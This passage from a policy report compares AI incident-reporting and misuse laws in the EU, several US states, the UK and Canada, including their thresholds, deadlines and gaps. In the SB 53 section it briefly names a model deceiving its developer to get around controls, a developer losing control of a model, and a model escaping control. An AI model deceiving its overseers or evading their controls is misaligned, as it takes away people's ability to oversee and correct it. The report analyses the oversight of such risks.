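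| EU Digital Services Act; fully in force since February 2024 | Online intermediaries serving the EU | Moderating content; for hosts, suspecting a crime that threatens life or safety | Police or courts, promptly, about such crimes | A transparency report at least once a year, except from small firms |
| California's SB 53; in force since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | A "critical safety incident" | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Reports on new models; large developers' safety frameworks; a yearly anonymised summary of incidents |
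| New York's RAISE Act; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | As in California | Much the same incidents | A new state office, within 72 hours; police or a safety agency within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Much the same, with incident summaries from January 2028 |
| US Take It Down Act; removal duty in force since May 2026 | Public platforms for users' content, of any size | A valid removal request from the person shown | Nobody, but the platform must remove the image within 48 hours | Nothing |
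| UK offence in the Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025 | Anyone | Possessing, making or supplying an AI tool made or adapted for creating CSAM | Nobody | Nothing |
| Canada's Bill C-34; in committee | Chatbots, social media and some other services, mostly above a user threshold | Operating the service | A new Digital Safety Commission, through a safety plan | Most of the plan |

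A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the AI Act's requirement to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A developer that signs it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code, and xAI signed the chapter that contains these deadlines. Meta refused to sign, so it still has the legal duty to report but hasn't promised to meet the code's deadlines.

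Suppose a terrorist uses a model's expert advice to make a nerve agent that kills 60 people, and the lab discovers this on a Monday. If more deaths are imminent, the lab must warn a suitable authority by Tuesday. Once the RAISE Act is in force, it must also report to New York's new office by Thursday. It would have ten days to report to the EU's AI Office and 15 to report to California's emergency office. The lab might describe the same attack to four bodies before it fully understands what happened. California and New York both let developers amend their first report.

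Illinois passed a similar law in mid-2026, according to KPMG (2026), which says the three states' rules could become a national standard in practice. However, a Senate draft reported in September would override state AI laws and impose a duty of care on AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A month earlier, OpenAI had asked California to expand the safeguards in SB 53 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

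### Dangerous models and abusive users

A report about a dangerous model event describes what a model did or made possible, and it goes to a regulator that may want the developer to change something. A report about an abusive user describes a person, and it goes to the police or to NCMEC. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are mainly about the first kind. California recognises four types of critical safety incident:

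- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and a person is injured or dies
- a "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm
- the developer loses control of the model, and a person is injured or dies
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

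Very little of the misuse that companies have disclosed fits these definitions. Using a chatbot to plan a shooting doesn't, however many people die, because ordinary guns aren't on the list of weapons. The millions of sexualised images that Grok generated don't fit either. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 came closer, since Claude carried out much of the attack with little human input. But California would have required a report only if the attack had also met the law's tests for human oversight and scale.

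Three of the four types of critical safety incident also require someone to have suffered harm. If a lab catches a user getting real help making a nerve agent and bans him before he makes any, it doesn't have to tell California. The 24-hour rule doesn't require a report either, because it applies only once a critical safety incident has occurred.

A narrow definition suits an emergency office, which couldn't do much with a hundred thousand reports of phishing emails. Critics quoted by CalMatters (2025) objected that it leaves out harms such as disinformation and discrimination. The first summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official list of due dates. Even if that summary counts no incidents, it won't show how often people used AI for fraud or abuse. *Trust but Verify* (2026),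 a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says California still has to work on several things, including getting enough information on serious incidents to the government.

The EU's definition of a serious incident is much broader. A single death can qualify, even if the AI system led to it only indirectly. A murder planned with a chatbot's help might count if the developer learned of the connection. But if the developer bans the user in time to prevent the murder, it has no serious incident to report.

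The Digital Services Act comes closest to a duty to report dangerous users. Article 18 requires a hosting service to promptly inform the authorities if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, even if the crime is only likely to happen. This threshold is lower than the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI's reviewers looked for in the first Tumbler Ridge account. If the Act covers saved chats, OpenAI might have had to report a similar user in France or Germany.

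It is unsettled whether the Act covers chatbots. The Act defines hosting as storing information at a user's request, which describes a social network better than a chatbot. In its February 2026 transparency report, Anthropic accepted that "some aspects" of Claude.ai fall within the Act, but the report's overview doesn't list which ones. Anthropic also described working with its search provider to block the web addresses of illegal material, which is much like ordinary content moderation.

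That report also shows how poorly rules for social networks fit chatbots. The EU requires standard templates, and Anthropic wrote that their format is "not always suitable" for its service. For example, a social network can count the posts it removed, but when Claude refuses a request there is no post to remove. The report covers May to December 2025 and only the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the Act, so it omits much of what Anthropic does about misuse. Readers also can't compare its figures with the 1.45 million accounts that Anthropic banned in the second half of 2025, because that total covers a different period and isn't limited to the EU.

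### Providers below the thresholds

Most misuse laws with a size threshold leave out the small image tools and companion apps that have some of the weakest safeguards. The laws on powerful models also do not cover some products of the largest labs.

| Provider | California and New York | EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Canada's C-34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large lab, chatbot model above 10²⁶ operations | Covered | Covered | Covered above the user threshold |
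| Large lab, chatbot model between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ | No duty to report incidents with that model | Covered | Covered above the user threshold |
| Small companion app on another company's model | Not covered | Not covered | Only above the threshold or if the government designates it |
| Nudify site | Not covered | Not covered, though the Act now bans nudify tools | Only if regulations add its category |
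| Person running an open model at home | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The second row matters because most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer. If one of those models caused a catastrophe, SB 53 would encourage Anthropic to report it but wouldn't require it to. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute have usually been too high. Outsiders may thus believe that the law covers a model when it doesn't.

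California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the state's definitions, and it must consider whether people outside a company can check if a model is covered. A test based on what a model can do would reflect the model's danger more closely than one based on the computing power used to train it, but would be harder to apply in advance. A developer can estimate the size of a training run before it starts but may not know what the model can do until later.

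Under SB 53, only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework and summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments. Every developer of a model above the computing threshold must report incidents, whatever its revenue, although CalMatters reported that the law "only targets" companies above the revenue threshold. New York's law has the same split, but the penalties in Wiley's summary apply to large developers, so a small developer that failed to report an incident might face little consequence.

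Neither state exempts open-weight models. Under SB 53, a developer "deploys" a model when it lets others use, modify or copy it, which includes publishing the weights. The law also counts all of the developer's own training, including fine-tuning. If a company uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 2 × 10²⁵ to fine-tune it, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model is covered. An amateur who downloads the model and removes its refusals isn't a frontier developer, because the definition depends on how much computing power that person used. The original developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, but it has few ways to discover what people do with the model on their own computers.

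New York's law also covers foreign companies, because it applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, wherever the developer is based. Collecting a fine is harder if the company has no American office. Canada has this problem with nearly every large chatbot. Steel and colleagues note that the models are trained abroad, so Canada can regulate the public app and the system that developers use but not the model itself. They think C-34 is probably right to regulate the finished product, but they don't expect that to be enough.

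The California legislature acknowledged the gap below its thresholds, finding that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may eventually pose catastrophic risks and require further laws. Such models already enable everyday abuse. A nudify site, for example, can harm people with an image model that is years old.

### Laws on removal and abusive tools

The Take It Down Act has no size threshold, so a one-person forum has the same 48 hours as Meta to remove a reported image. The law covers both real and AI-made intimate images, and the person shown can request removal without finding out which tool made the image. The platform must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies, but this doesn't extend to different images of the same person, so a woman depicted in 100 different fakes may have to report each one.

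The Act also does little about the tool that made the picture. Its removal duty applies to platforms that offer the public a forum for users' content, or that regularly publish intimate images without consent. A nudify site that only sends each picture privately to its customer probably isn't covered. Platforms don't have to publish how many requests they receive or how quickly they act, so outsiders can't easily tell how well the 48-hour rule works, though the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces it, can investigate.

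Britain's proposed offence covers AI tools made or adapted to generate child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Because it includes possession, it would apply to someone who runs such a model at home and never shares a picture. It should also cover the custom models that the IWF found on a dark web forum. A general image generator such as Stable Diffusion presumably wouldn't be covered, even though offenders use such generators too, because nobody made or adapted it for that purpose. The police would usually have to seize a computer before they could find an offending file, so the offence may deter people without revealing much about how common these tools are.

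The EU's ban on nudify tools, which took effect in early December 2026, goes further than the British offence by including tools that make fake nude images of adults. Neither law creates a channel for reporting people who use these tools.

### Canada's bill

C-34 would be the first Canadian law to place direct safety duties on chatbot operators. It covers public online chatbots that can simulate a lasting human-like relationship, such as a friendship. That probably includes ChatGPT as well as companion apps. Operators would have to take adequate measures against seven kinds of harmful content, the same seven that the McGill audit was based on.

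They would also have to interrupt a conversation immediately when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available. The operator would have to tell the Digital Safety Commission what criteria, "if any", it uses to decide when to contact the police, but the bill doesn't require it to contact them. If it did, it would also have to report the number of notifications, the agencies notified and the circumstances.

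Much of this would become public. The published plan must leave out the circumstances of each case and anything that could harm an investigation, and companies may withhold trade secrets. Canadians should still usually learn how many users each large chatbot company reported and to which police force. OpenAI did not name the agencies when it announced its 200 referrals. Because of the words "if any", a company could lawfully have no criteria, but it would have to disclose that publicly. The bill does not require companies to find out what happened after a referral.

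The bill is not yet law. By 5 December 2026, a House of Commons committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so it will largely decide which amendments pass. Most of the argument has been about banning social media accounts for under-16s and the definition of hatred, with less attention to the chatbot rules.

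The law firm Torys (2026) notes that regulations have yet to set the number of users above which the bill would cover a service. A threshold of 1 million Canadian users would cover the famous chatbots but miss most companion apps, while a threshold of 50,000 could cover many firms with only a few staff. The government could also designate a smaller chatbot individually. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, criticised the bill for leaving dozens of such questions to regulations. One member of parliament had replied that settling them all in the text would take 1,500 pages.

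### How much companies disclose without being forced

Independent scorecards give a rough idea of what companies publish when the law doesn't require it. For the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index (2025), assessors found no Meta framework for reporting serious incidents and no commitment by Meta to notify governments when a model crosses a danger threshold. Meta publishes reports on its social networks, but the assessors found no equivalent for its most advanced AI models. They did their work in November 2025, before SB 53 took effect, and a company may have procedures that it doesn't publish.

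The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 to 40 in the 2025 edition. Part of the drop came from new indicators on usage data and monitoring, which made the index harder to score well on, and from the inclusion of several companies for the first time. Most of the indicators don't concern misuse, so the total score is a poor guide to it. The index's more relevant finding is that the use and effects of models were among the topics companies disclosed least about.

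Both scorecards measure disclosure, so a company could score well by clearly describing a monitoring system that misses nearly everything, or badly by saying little about its excellent reviewers.

### Whether every provider should report alike

If uniform rules required every provider to count reports by user and separate finished images from failed attempts, xAI's and OpenAI's totals would be roughly comparable, though their detection would still differ.

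The paperwork would burden small firms more than large ones. If it took one full-time employee, that would be a seventh of the staff at the companion app Nomi, but 0.02% of the staff at a company with 5,000 people. That is a good reason to give small firms a simpler form. Exempting them entirely is harder to defend, because the harm an app can do depends little on how many people the company employs. C-34 lets the government designate small services, which is a sensible compromise provided that the government does so before a scandal occurs.

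Defensive over-reporting is a greater risk for some duties than for others. Amazon's million false alarms came from software matching files in bulk, whereas critical safety incidents are rare enough for a lab's senior staff to consider each one. New York's 72-hour deadline could still encourage premature reports, because the period can start as soon as a developer has a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. Wiley lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including for failing to report an incident, but none for reporting in good faith an incident that turns out to be harmless. A cautious lawyer would advise sending the report, and the office would have to sort the real emergencies from the rest.

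Surveillance is the most serious drawback of any duty to report users. Before C-34 existed, Geist argued in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI Chatbots* that a prompt resembles a private message or a search query more than a public post, because only the user and the provider normally see it. Canada had already backed away from a plan for platforms to monitor users and report quickly to the police, after critics warned in 2021 that it would lead to over-reporting. Geist preferred a law that makes companies disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them.

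C-34 partly follows that advice. It requires operators to disclose information about police referrals but does not require them to make referrals, and it states that they need not proactively search for harmful content. But a chatbot can interrupt a user who talks of killing someone only if software checks what users write. This check could happen within the conversation, with no record and no human reader, which would be much less intrusive than sending every flag to a reviewer. A company worried about penalties might still keep records to prove that its system worked.

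Rules that require only totals and methods carry less of this risk because they don't reward a company for handing over more names, though they can still reward it for not looking for dangerous users. For everyday misuse, C-34 handles this problem better than the American state laws do. Each safety plan must assess how well the company's measures work and describe the indicators used in that assessment. The Commission could also accredit outsiders and order companies to give them access to data. A chatbot company that reported no dangerous users would then have to explain how it had looked for them.
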